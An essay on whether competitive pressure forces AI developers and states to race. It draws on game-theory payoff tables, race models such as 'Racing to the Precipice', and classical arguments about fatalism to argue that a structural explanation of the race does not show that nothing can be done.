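# Can Collective Action Change the AI Race? Structural Explanations and the Risk of Fatalism

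## What does it mean to explain the AI race by its structure?

The AI race is the competition among companies and among states to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Some of the people who run it would like it to slow down. The usual explanation for why it does not is that each competitor has to move fast because the others will.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers (the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability) gave that explanation in a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They wrote that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society might need a way to gain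 time. But they said each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up.

In late 2026 the big US developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are racing each other, and the United States is racing China. Fortune (2026) described the American companies as normally in fierce competition and under enormous commercial pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US companies and officials also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap, according to the same article.

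The signers explain the pressure without mentioning who runs the companies. This is a structural explanation, which explains an outcome by the positions and incentives of the actors and implies that different people in the same positions would act alike. In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2015) borrows a classroom example from Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides before the exam that there will be one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her paper is the best. The fact that it was original and thoughtful is not the whole reason, since other students might have written original and thoughtful papers too, and only one of them could get the A. Facts about the other forty-nine students don't explain why they did not get an A, because there would still have been only one A if they had all worked twice as hard.

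The rival kind of explanation appeals to character and choice. For example, the founders may race because they are ambitious, reckless, or sincerely convinced that the technology is safer in their hands than in anyone else's. One way to tell the two kinds of explanation apart is to imagine replacing a company's chief executive with someone more cautious, while keeping the same investors and rivals. If the company would go on at about the same speed, structure explains the speed. If it would slow down a lot, the original chief executive's character and choices explain more than structure does. Often both explanations are needed, because they answer different questions. Structure may explain why anyone running the company would race, while only character and luck explain why one company got ahead of another.

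The review article *Social structural explanation* distinguishes two ways structure can explain what people do. Structure can shape what they believe and want, so that executives who spend years in a race come to think racing is right. Or it can reward one course of action without changing their beliefs. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit illustrate this second kind of explanation with a sealed flask of water on a flame. The flask will crack, and it hardly matters which molecule hits the glass. Applied to AI, this is the bolder claim, because it predicts that even people who dislike the race will take part. *Pacing the Frontier* is some evidence for it, since the signatories work for the companies that are racing. The evidence isn't strong, because someone who races for enjoyment also has good reason to say he is under pressure.

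### The race as a collective action problem

In a collective action problem, actors who each choose alone produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then researchers at OpenAI, described in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* how this could happen to AI safety. One company cuts its spending on testing and security to move faster. Its rivals fall behind, so they cut theirs too. The companies end up in roughly the same competitive positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems.

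Some collective action problems are not worth solving. A price war is a collective action problem for sellers, but it benefits their customers, which is why antitrust law forbids companies from agreeing to end one. Askell and colleagues argue that the AI race is different if it pushes safety below both what the companies themselves would prefer and what is good for everyone else.

Askell and colleagues' definition is looser than an older one by the social theorist Jon Elster. Elster requires that each actor do better by not cooperating *regardless* of what the others do. Their definition requires only that each actor do better by not cooperating given what it *expects* the others to do. This difference separates two quite different games.

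Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and each either paces or races. The tables below list A's payoff first, and a higher number means an outcome the developer likes better. The numbers are only illustrative. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This holds even if A fully believes B's promise to pace. If p is the probability that B paces, racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p to A, and pacing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p, so racing is ahead by 1 whatever p is. Only a change in the payoffs would alter that, such as a penalty of more than 1 for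 racing.

The 4 in that table rests on an assumption, namely that whoever wins a hurried race gets a system that does what its makers intended. If there is a serious chance that the winner loses control of it, winning alone is a much poorer prize. Lower the 4 to 2.5 and leave everything else as it was:

| Assurance game | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

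Now A's best move depends on B. A does better by pacing if B paces (3 against 2.5) and by racing if B races (2 against 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both developers pace and one where both race, because in either case neither gains by switching alone. Both developers prefer the outcome where they both pace.

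A should pace if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will pace too. If p is the probability that B paces, pacing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, as before. Racing is now worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. The two are equal when 1.5p = 1, which gives p = 2/3. At even odds, A should still race (2.25 against 2), but at four chances in five it should pace (2.6 against 2.4).

The two-thirds threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs, so it should not be taken as an estimate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions that only the order of the payoffs in its own tables deserves weight, and the order is enough to tell one game from the other. If winning alone is worth 2.9, A needs to be about 91 percent sure that B will pace. If it is worth 2, the threshold is one-half. Raising the payoff of the developer who paces while the other races from 1 to 1.5 instead has the same effect. This is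 one reason why verification, the means of checking that another party is keeping an agreement, matters so much in this subject. A developer that can spot cheating early loses less by having trusted the other.

Real developers can pace a little or a lot, may neglect safety without meaning to, and can't always tell whether a rival is keeping its word. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which Askell and colleagues think generally makes cooperation easier than a payoff table for a single round suggests.

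People disagree about which table fits. Axios called the situation of mid-2026 a classic prisoner's dilemma, and Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the same name in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to superintelligence is an assurance game. The complaint in *Pacing the Frontier* about pressure not to slow down alone fits both games, because a developer that paces alone gets 1, its worst result, in either table. The wish for a joint agreement also fits both, since 3 each beats 2 each in either game. The games differ in how a developer would behave if it were confident that its rivals had slowed, and no frontier developer has yet been in that position.

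Some advocates of speed would reject both tables. If the danger is small and the benefits of early AI are large, everyone racing may be better than everyone pacing, even for the racers, and there would be no collective action problem to solve. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions this possibility, which it calls Deadlock.

### Fatalism, and three claims that people run together

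Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. *Fate, Fatalism, and Agency in Stoicism* (1999) retells Cicero's story of Daphitas, who was fated to die by falling from a horse. He kept away from horses, but died by falling off a rock called "the horse".

Determinism is a different doctrine, which holds that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including human decisions. But those decisions are themselves among the causes of what happens next, and different decisions would have led to something else. The same essay calls it a common fallacy to reason that if everything is settled in advance, it makes no difference what we decide. Even if competitive pressure fully determined what every chief executive chooses, the race would still happen through those choices, and a different pressure would produce different ones.

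Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, finds fatalism about all human action barely coherent on the face of it. But fatalism about a single outcome can be reasonable when people can't change that outcome, as with the tide. Fatalism about the AI race might therefore be true, but it needs evidence, and defining terms is not enough to dismiss it.

Pessimism is weaker than fatalism. A pessimist expects things to go badly but can think that action would improve the odds. Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, described a "deadly race" and concluded that "we must coordinate to slow down", which is gloomy but not fatalistic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was severely pessimistic when he wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed fanciful and the odds of a good enough one slim. Hunter Ash, who places himself about as far from the AI safety camp as a person can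 be, went further in 2026: "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner and Ash to dispute them.

Ash's sentence shows how easily an explanation of the race can become a judgment about it. Arguments about the race tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs its own support: that structure explains the race, that nobody can change the structure, and that nobody is responsible for the result.

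In the exam example, the grading rule explains why only one student got an A, and the teacher can drop the rule next term. So a structure can explain an outcome completely and still be easy to change. People often point to a structure because they want to change it. *Social structural explanation* reports the philosopher Robin Zheng's view that, of all the conditions that produce an event, we pick as "the cause" the ones we are prepared to alter. *Pacing the Frontier* fits this view, since it blames competitive pressure and asks for tools to relieve it. The AI race may have no equivalent of the teacher, because no single person or government sets the terms on which the United States and China compete. That is a real reason to doubt that the exam is a good guide to the race, but it rests on facts about AI and needs an argument separate from the structural explanation.

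A structural explanation doesn't remove responsibility either. In another of Haslanger's examples, Clyde, a British subject, stands up when the Queen enters the room. His position explains why he stands, but he still does so freely. Pressure can excuse people, but it excuses some more than others. A developer has a fair excuse for not slowing down alone if a less careful rival would immediately take its place. Its excuse is much weaker if it also lobbies against rules that would slow everyone. People can also be to blame for something no one can now undo, like someone who starts a fire that grows too large to put out.

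## Does competition force AI developers to race?

In the payoff tables, a developer either paces or races. Real developers decide how much safety work to do, and the amount depends on how far ahead they are and how much they would mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that decision, which shows how competition alone could lead careful people to build something dangerous.

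### How much safety the leader can afford

Several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

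Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that likes its rivals but expects them to misuse the technology also has a high e.

Suppose everyone can see everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − D, and that is then its chance of success and its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets s(1 − e). So it overtakes when

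s − D > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore be as safe as s = D/e and still win. If D/e is 1 or more, it can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader sets its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but staying behind is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to. If the leader set its safety to 0.6, the follower would cut its own to 0.4 and overtake, because winning would be worth 0.4 and staying behind only 0.3. Halving the enmity to 0.25 lets the leader raise its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 instead has the same effect.

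Neither developer in this example is reckless. The leader would like to be safer, and the follower would be better off if the leader were, but the follower can't credibly promise not to take advantage of the leader's caution.

The result depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. In one version of the model, no team knows any capability, even its own. The researchers thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. In this version, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Winning is worth s to a team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams, so winning instead of a rival is worth se. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε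 raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, but it loses ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), and safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises.

The table puts μ = 2 into their formulas for three states of knowledge.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
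|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger here because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. According to the paper's abstract, danger rises the more teams know about each other, but the results in the body are more mixed. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. For example, with two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

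Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can slightly lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race.

In the model, it is dangerous for teams to know how capable their rivals are. Verification checks whether rivals are keeping an agreement, and the teams in the model have no agreement to check, so this result is not a case against verification.

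Armstrong and colleagues didn't conclude that disaster was inevitable. They recommended building trust, sharing technology, merging teams and agreeing on common aims, all of which reduce either the enmity between teams (e) or the number of teams (n). They thought the importance of capability relative to risk-taking (μ) depended mostly on the technology, though funders could favor lines of research in which cutting corners on safety gains little.

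### Selection, with nobody deciding

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that competition can push societies toward particular technologies even if nobody calculates the strategic benefits. Some tools and institutions bring wealth and military strength. Societies that adopt them conquer or outgrow the others, or the others copy them to survive. Over time, the technologies that remain in use are the ones that help a society compete, whether or not they improve anyone's life. Dafoe called this military–economic adaptationism.

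He was careful about where it applies. The most important condition is scale, because people studying different scales can see different things and both be right. A historian who follows one laboratory for five years will see engineers, funders and users arguing over designs that could have turned out many ways. Someone who compares hundreds of societies over several centuries will see most of them end up with the same weapons and the same kinds of factory.

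The argument also holds only if competition is strong enough to harm those who abstain. Japan's rulers were able to keep out most Western contact for more than two centuries because no strong power was pressing on them. Soon after American warships arrived in 1853, the rulers began buying and building Western ships and guns.

The selection argument is mainly about abstaining from AI, though, whereas pacing only delays it. The argument gives good reason to expect that a country that refuses advanced AI forever will lose ground to countries that use it, but much less reason to expect this of a country that gets it two years late. How much it counts against pacing depends on how long a delay a competitor can survive.

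Past technologies suggest that a lead in AI may take a fairly long time to produce a military advantage. *Engines of power*, by Ding and Dafoe, argues that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer have broad but slow military effects, largely through indirect gains in productivity across the economy. If AI follows that pattern, a year's lead in the best model will matter less militarily than talk of a race implies. But AI might not follow it, since no earlier general-purpose technology could do the research that improved it. *Pacing the Frontier* says AI is close to doing that, in which case a delay of months could matter much more than it did with electricity.

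The psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2014) made the broadest version of the structural argument in *Meditations on Moloch*. He describes competition that makes everyone give up something they value, and names it after Moloch, an ancient god to whom parents were said to sacrifice their children.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, every farm earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1. The others see him doing better and switch theirs off too, until everyone is back to earning nothing.

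Alexander calls this kind of collective action problem a multipolar trap. Safety work at an AI company looks a lot like the filter.

Alexander concludes that only a power above the competitors can end such a trap. A government could order the fish farmers to run their filters, but governments also compete with each other. He thinks an authoritarian state that tried to isolate itself from competition would probably lose to less constrained foreigners. He hopes for a superintelligent AI, which he calls a Gardener, that would look after human values and be too powerful for anyone to compete with.

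That conclusion is awkward to apply to the AI race, because the Gardener, the proposed way out of the trap, is also what developers are racing to build. People persuaded by it might want to wait until someone knows how to build the Gardener properly, or to build it before a rival does.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019). He accepted that perfect competition would destroy everything people value except the ability to compete, but argued that competition usually isn't close to perfect. Most competitors have some slack, such as savings, loyal customers or a product nobody else can match, and they can use some of it for things they care about. Alexander also listed spare resources among the reasons that traps haven't already destroyed everything people value, but he expected technology to erode most of these protections. In AI, companies with other large businesses, such as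 Google and Meta, have more slack than companies whose only business is AI.

Another reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that making them 95 percent selfish would be enough for niceness to win. In the fish farm example, an owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 owners $1 each. If being 95 percent selfish means giving their losses a weight of 5 percent, he counts those losses as about $50 and still switches it off. He would have to give them a weight of around 30 percent to keep it on.

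A little altruism should do more to deter developers from cutting corners in AI, because a disaster would harm billions of people and the gain from cutting a corner is small in comparison. But an executive who cares a great deal about those people can still cut the corner if they are sure that a rival will take the same risk anyway.

### When unsafe development wins

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models selection mathematically. Developers race through W rounds toward a large final prize B and earn a smaller income b in each round. A safe developer pays a cost for its precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves at a faster speed s (the letter meant safety in the previous model), but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate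 their best strategy, and they occasionally make mistakes or experiment. The model tracks which behavior spreads.

When the race is short and the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way, the results depend on only two numbers, s and p. Payoffs here are per round, so a prize that arrives sooner is worth more, and they are scaled so that a safe developer that wins alone gets 1. Two safe developers share the prize and get 1/2 each. Two unsafe developers get (1 − p)s/2 each. If an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe developer takes the whole prize and gets (1 − p)s, and the safe one gets nothing.

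Both developers are better off both being safe than both being unsafe when 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/s. Under this kind of copying, however, a behavior tends to take over if it does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Safe development does so when 1/2 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between these values, the behavior that spreads is not the best one for the developers.

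| Risk of setback (p), with s = 1.5 | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Unsafe | Harms the developers |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | Unsafe | Helps |
| **0.7** | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.45 | Unsafe | Helps |
| **0.9** | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | Safe | Little or none |

The row for 0.5 is a prisoner's dilemma. The row for 0.7 is an assurance game, yet unsafe development still spreads, so a race can go badly even when the payoffs are more favorable to cooperation. In the row for 0.2, everyone gains from speed, which is roughly what advocates of speed believe about AI.

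Han and colleagues also let developers retaliate by starting out safe and then copying what their rival did in the previous round. Retaliation makes almost no difference in a short race, because it can't win back a prize that goes to the faster developer, although Askell and colleagues expected repeated interactions like this to make cooperation easier. Inspections that take one round's income from a cheating developer also have little effect. With more than two developers, the dilemma arises in more cases, and safety no longer spreads by itself under any conditions, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize.

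In long races, by contrast, the income from each round matters more than a distant prize. Safe and retaliating developers usually win out, and the chance of being caught matters more than speed. If the risk is low and monitoring is fairly tight, the dilemma can reverse, and developers may be more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking should be encouraged in such cases. Many people at frontier developers expect major breakthroughs soon, and if they are right, the short race describes their situation better.

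The advice against enforcement at low risk needs a large caveat, because the model includes only the racers' payoffs. Han and colleagues extend it to setbacks that the racers share, but they still leave out people outside the race. A one-in-five chance of losing its own investment may be a good bet for a company, but the same chance of killing people who never agreed to the risk would be appalling. For dangers of that kind, enforcement could be worth having even if p were far below 0.33.

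The model also treats developers as alike and equally likely to meet each other. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), replaced this with networks in which a few developers have many connections and much more influence than the rest. In these networks, the behaviour that spreads conflicted much less with what is good for the group. A regulator might therefore achieve a lot by influencing a few prominent companies, which is encouraging because only a few develop frontier AI. *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, a plain-language companion to this research in The Conversation, says there are hundreds of AI races with different goals, from marketing software to weapons, so a rule that helps in one could do harm in another.

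Nobody has measured p for frontier AI, but experts have given opinions on a related question. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, and the experts could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts on average gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years.

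That figure can't be used directly as p in the model, because it covers a whole industry and counts harm to outsiders. The experts also considered a scenario with practical countermeasures, in which they still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics was no longer one of them. So the panel thought the race was among the gravest dangers, but that practical measures could reduce it. These are opinions, though, and the experts had no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

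### Does speed serve the racer?

All these results depend on how valuable winning is and how bad losing is, and people disagree most about those values. The follower's choice in *Racing to the Precipice* illustrates the dispute. Suppose a rival has a 70 percent chance of building a system that works as intended, and a developer could overtake it only by accepting a 40 percent chance for its own system. Overtaking is then worth 0.4. If e, the developer's loss when its rival succeeds, is 0.2, staying behind is worth 0.56, so overtaking would be foolish even for a selfish developer. If e is 0.9, staying behind is worth 0.07, and overtaking looks clearly better. The two choices are equal when e is about 0.43.

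Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI might not be an arms race. She compared developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but anyone who sprints might break the ice and drown everyone, including themselves. If AI is like that, going slowly can be the best choice for a single developer even without an agreement.

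*Against racing to AGI*, from July 2025, argues that the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and someone else is racing or soon will be. AGI here means AI that can act on its own over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. The paper uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

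The paper first grants all four assumptions and argues that racing would still be much more dangerous than its advocates allow. One danger is losing control of the AI. Another is that a country that expects a rival to gain total dominance has a reason to attack first. A third is that better intelligence gathering with AI could expose the submarines and missiles that nuclear deterrence relies on. Making AI do what its makers intend would not remove the last two dangers.

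If AI development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one arrives. This is the reply to advocates of racing, who often say that slowing down wouldn't help safety research because researchers need advanced models to study and to work with. A race also makes much of the testing pointless, because finding out that a system is dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

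The paper then questions whether winning the race would bring dominance, since a slightly better AI may not give its owner power over a rival with a slightly worse one. If dominance requires a huge lead, rivals have many ways to prevent it, such as stealing the model, learning from its outputs, sabotaging the project or, in the extreme, bombing the data center.

This is a good argument that winning is worth less than people think, but easily stolen leads have two opposing effects in the formula s = D/e. Losing matters less, so e is smaller. D is smaller too, which gives the leader less room to be careful. Whether the race becomes safer on balance depends on whether e or D shrinks more.

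The paper summarizes its case by revising a payoff table in three steps. The table starts as a prisoner's dilemma in which winning alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. The first step lowers mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and the second lowers winning alone to 3 because of doubts about the prize. The paper says that racing is then no longer the dominant choice, but this is true only in a narrow sense. Racing and restraint are now equally good against a rival who holds back, but racing is still better against a rival who races, so a developer never does worse by racing. The table becomes an assurance game only in the last step, which raises mutual restraint from 3 to 5 for the benefits of cooperating. The argument therefore depends heavily on the value of cooperation, which the paper supports less than the other numbers.

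Advocates of speed can also answer that the winner may be hostile. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building it first. If the first country to build AGI can dictate terms to everyone else, and that country might be a dictatorship, e is close to 1. At e = 1, staying behind is worth nothing, so any chance of success justifies overtaking. The pressure to race then returns in full, and general warnings about danger do not remove it. Someone would have to show that the danger is worse than defeat, or that the rival's victory would not be so terrible.

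In every table in *Against racing to AGI*, a country facing a committed racer does better by racing than by holding back. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if it were *certain* that its rival would race regardless, but it notes that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would count against racing even then.

Its main answer is that nobody is ever in that position, since what one country does changes what the other does. It added that there was no real race to AGI yet in mid-2025, because governments were investing little and researchers still moved freely between laboratories and countries. That second claim looks weaker now, at least for companies. A year later, the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* described intense pressure to keep up. But the main answer doesn't depend on the second claim, because a rival who is already racing may still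 respond to what others do.

The argument about a hostile winner also fits some races better than others. It may describe how the US and Chinese governments see each other, but it is much harder to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies under the same laws. If each treats the other's success as close to a disaster, the explanation has to be money, or the belief that only its own people can be trusted with the technology. Neither concerns national survival. An agreement between the companies wouldn't need to settle anything between the United States and China, though it would have to address the fear that China would use a pause to catch up.

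### What the models hold fixed

The models' arithmetic is sound. Given their assumptions, competition pushes developers toward danger, and replacing the people in charge wouldn't help much. But the models assume that the players, the payoffs, the rules, and what everyone knows are fixed, and they can't be used to show that these will stay fixed.

Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of teams in advance and treat each team as a single decision-maker. Real companies merge, split and fail, their employees can leave or refuse work, and their investors can lose patience. In their model, every team also has the same enmity toward every other, although an American developer may well feel differently about a neighbor in San Francisco than about a laboratory in Beijing.

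In the model, the payoffs also stay fixed during the race, so no accident frightens everyone halfway through and no court makes a careless developer pay for the harm it does. The developers also agree on how dangerous it is to cut corners. In practice, that may be the most disputed fact, and developers who think the risk is tiny will race for reasons that have little to do with their competitors.

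The rules matter most. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that any team may cut safety as far as it likes and that no team can make a binding promise. Suppose, in the earlier example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a law barred teams from going below a safety level of 0.8. The follower could no longer undercut the leader by dropping to 0.2. The leader's 0.2 lead would keep it ahead at any safety level up to 1, so it could be completely safe, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 percent to zero. Both teams would gain, with the leader's payoff rising from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5.

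The teams, their abilities and their dislike of each other are unchanged. But somebody has to be able to see how safe each team is and stop any team that falls below the minimum. A government could do that within one country, but nobody now has that authority over both the United States and China.

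## If structure drives the race, does it follow that nothing can be done?

At an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart News on September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained why the United States would not slow down on AI. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that his remarks seemed aimed at Americans who object to large data centers near their homes.

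Bessent argues that China won't pause, and that if the United States pauses anyway, China will pull ahead, which would be a disaster. He concludes that the United States must not pause. This is a respectable argument against pausing alone, which gave a developer its worst result in both payoff tables.

The argument also counts against pausing *together* only if "the Chinese won't pause" means that China won't pause whatever the United States does or offers, including a deal in which both countries stop and each can check on the other. That claim needs evidence about what China would accept, and the pressure on the United States is not evidence of that. It is plausible that China won't pause if the United States stops on its own and asks for nothing in return, but that leaves a joint pause open.

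A Chinese official could say the same thing with the countries swapped. If the race is an assurance game, both officials could be right about what the other country will do, even though both countries would prefer a joint pause.

Bessent himself has treated China's conduct as dependent on America's. In May 2026 he said that Beijing was interested in discussing AI guardrails because of the American lead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Two weeks after the Breitbart event he announced a formal dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to the Brazilian news report *Bessent diz que EUA e China formalizam diálogo sobre IA* (2026). Guardrails and incident channels are far less than a pause, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that nothing America does can affect what China does.

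If Bessent is a fatalist at all, he is one only about restraint, not about the race as a whole. He wants America to win, and he would have no reason to care where the data centers go if he thought the result would be the same whatever anyone did.

### The idle argument

The step from "this has a cause" to "there is no point in acting" is very old. Cicero's *de Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BC, records a version that philosophers call the idle argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way, so calling a doctor is pointless. Cicero remarks that anyone who accepted this would spend their whole life doing nothing. He also notes that the argument works equally well without fate, if we say only that it has always been true, or always been false, that you will recover.

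The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that fate governs everything, replied that some outcomes are fated only together with the actions that lead to them. Socrates may be fated to die on a certain day whatever he does. But Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and the athlete Milo can't be fated to compete at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, if you are fated to recover because a doctor treats you, you are also fated to call the doctor.

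The idle argument fails because "you will recover" does not imply "you will recover *whether or not you call a doctor*". Similarly, someone may have good reason to predict that the AI race will still be going in two years, but only evidence about what negotiation can do would support the further claim that it will still be going whether or not governments negotiate.

Carneades, who led the rival Academy, thought Chrysippus had answered too quickly. He argued that if every event follows from earlier causes, the causes form one connected whole and nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. His objection has some force, because Chrysippus shows that the doctor matters, but if fate also settles whether you call one, it is hard to see what remains for you to decide. Scholars still disagree about how well the Stoics answered such objections.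 *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that one later version of the idle argument does succeed against them.

That dispute matters less for AI, because the claim is that competitive pressure settles how fast companies and countries build AI, and hardly anyone extends it to every human decision. A more relevant limit on Chrysippus's reply is that doctors can't cure everything. If a disease is incurable, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor. So his reply shows only that the race having a cause doesn't settle whether anyone can slow it.

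John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, made a similar distinction without appealing to fate. He believed that human actions have causes, and that anyone who knew a person's character and motives thoroughly could predict what that person would do. A fatalist, he wrote, also believes that there is no use in struggling against what is coming. Mill blamed the word "necessity" for the confusion between these two views. When people say that someone without food will necessarily die, they mean that nothing can prevent it. Poison also causes death, but an antidote or a stomach pump sometimes prevents it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes this as a distinction between irresistible and resistible causes, and Mill counted the causes of human action as resistible.

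Competitive pressure also looks resistible, at least in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a legal safety minimum would be enough to counteract it.

Mill's opponents were followers of the social reformer Robert Owen, who held that circumstances form a person's character. Mill agreed, but pointed out that a person's own wish to change is one of those circumstances. The Owenites could answer that the wish also comes from circumstances. Mill accepted this but thought it harmless, because fatalism can only discourage someone who already has the wish, and that person can act on it.

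Many people at frontier developers wish the race were slower. But while wanting to change can do a lot to change a person's own habits, one executive's wish does much less to change an industry. Mill's argument applies to the race only if people who share the wish can act together.

### What a structural explanation holds fixed

Haslanger describes throwing her dog a ball with a treat stuffed inside. The ball goes over the edge of a hill and rolls into a gully. To explain why the treat is in the gully, she could trace its every movement, but it is better to say that the treat was in the ball and the ball rolled down the hill. That explanation would still hold if the wind had been stronger or the ball had been made of something else.

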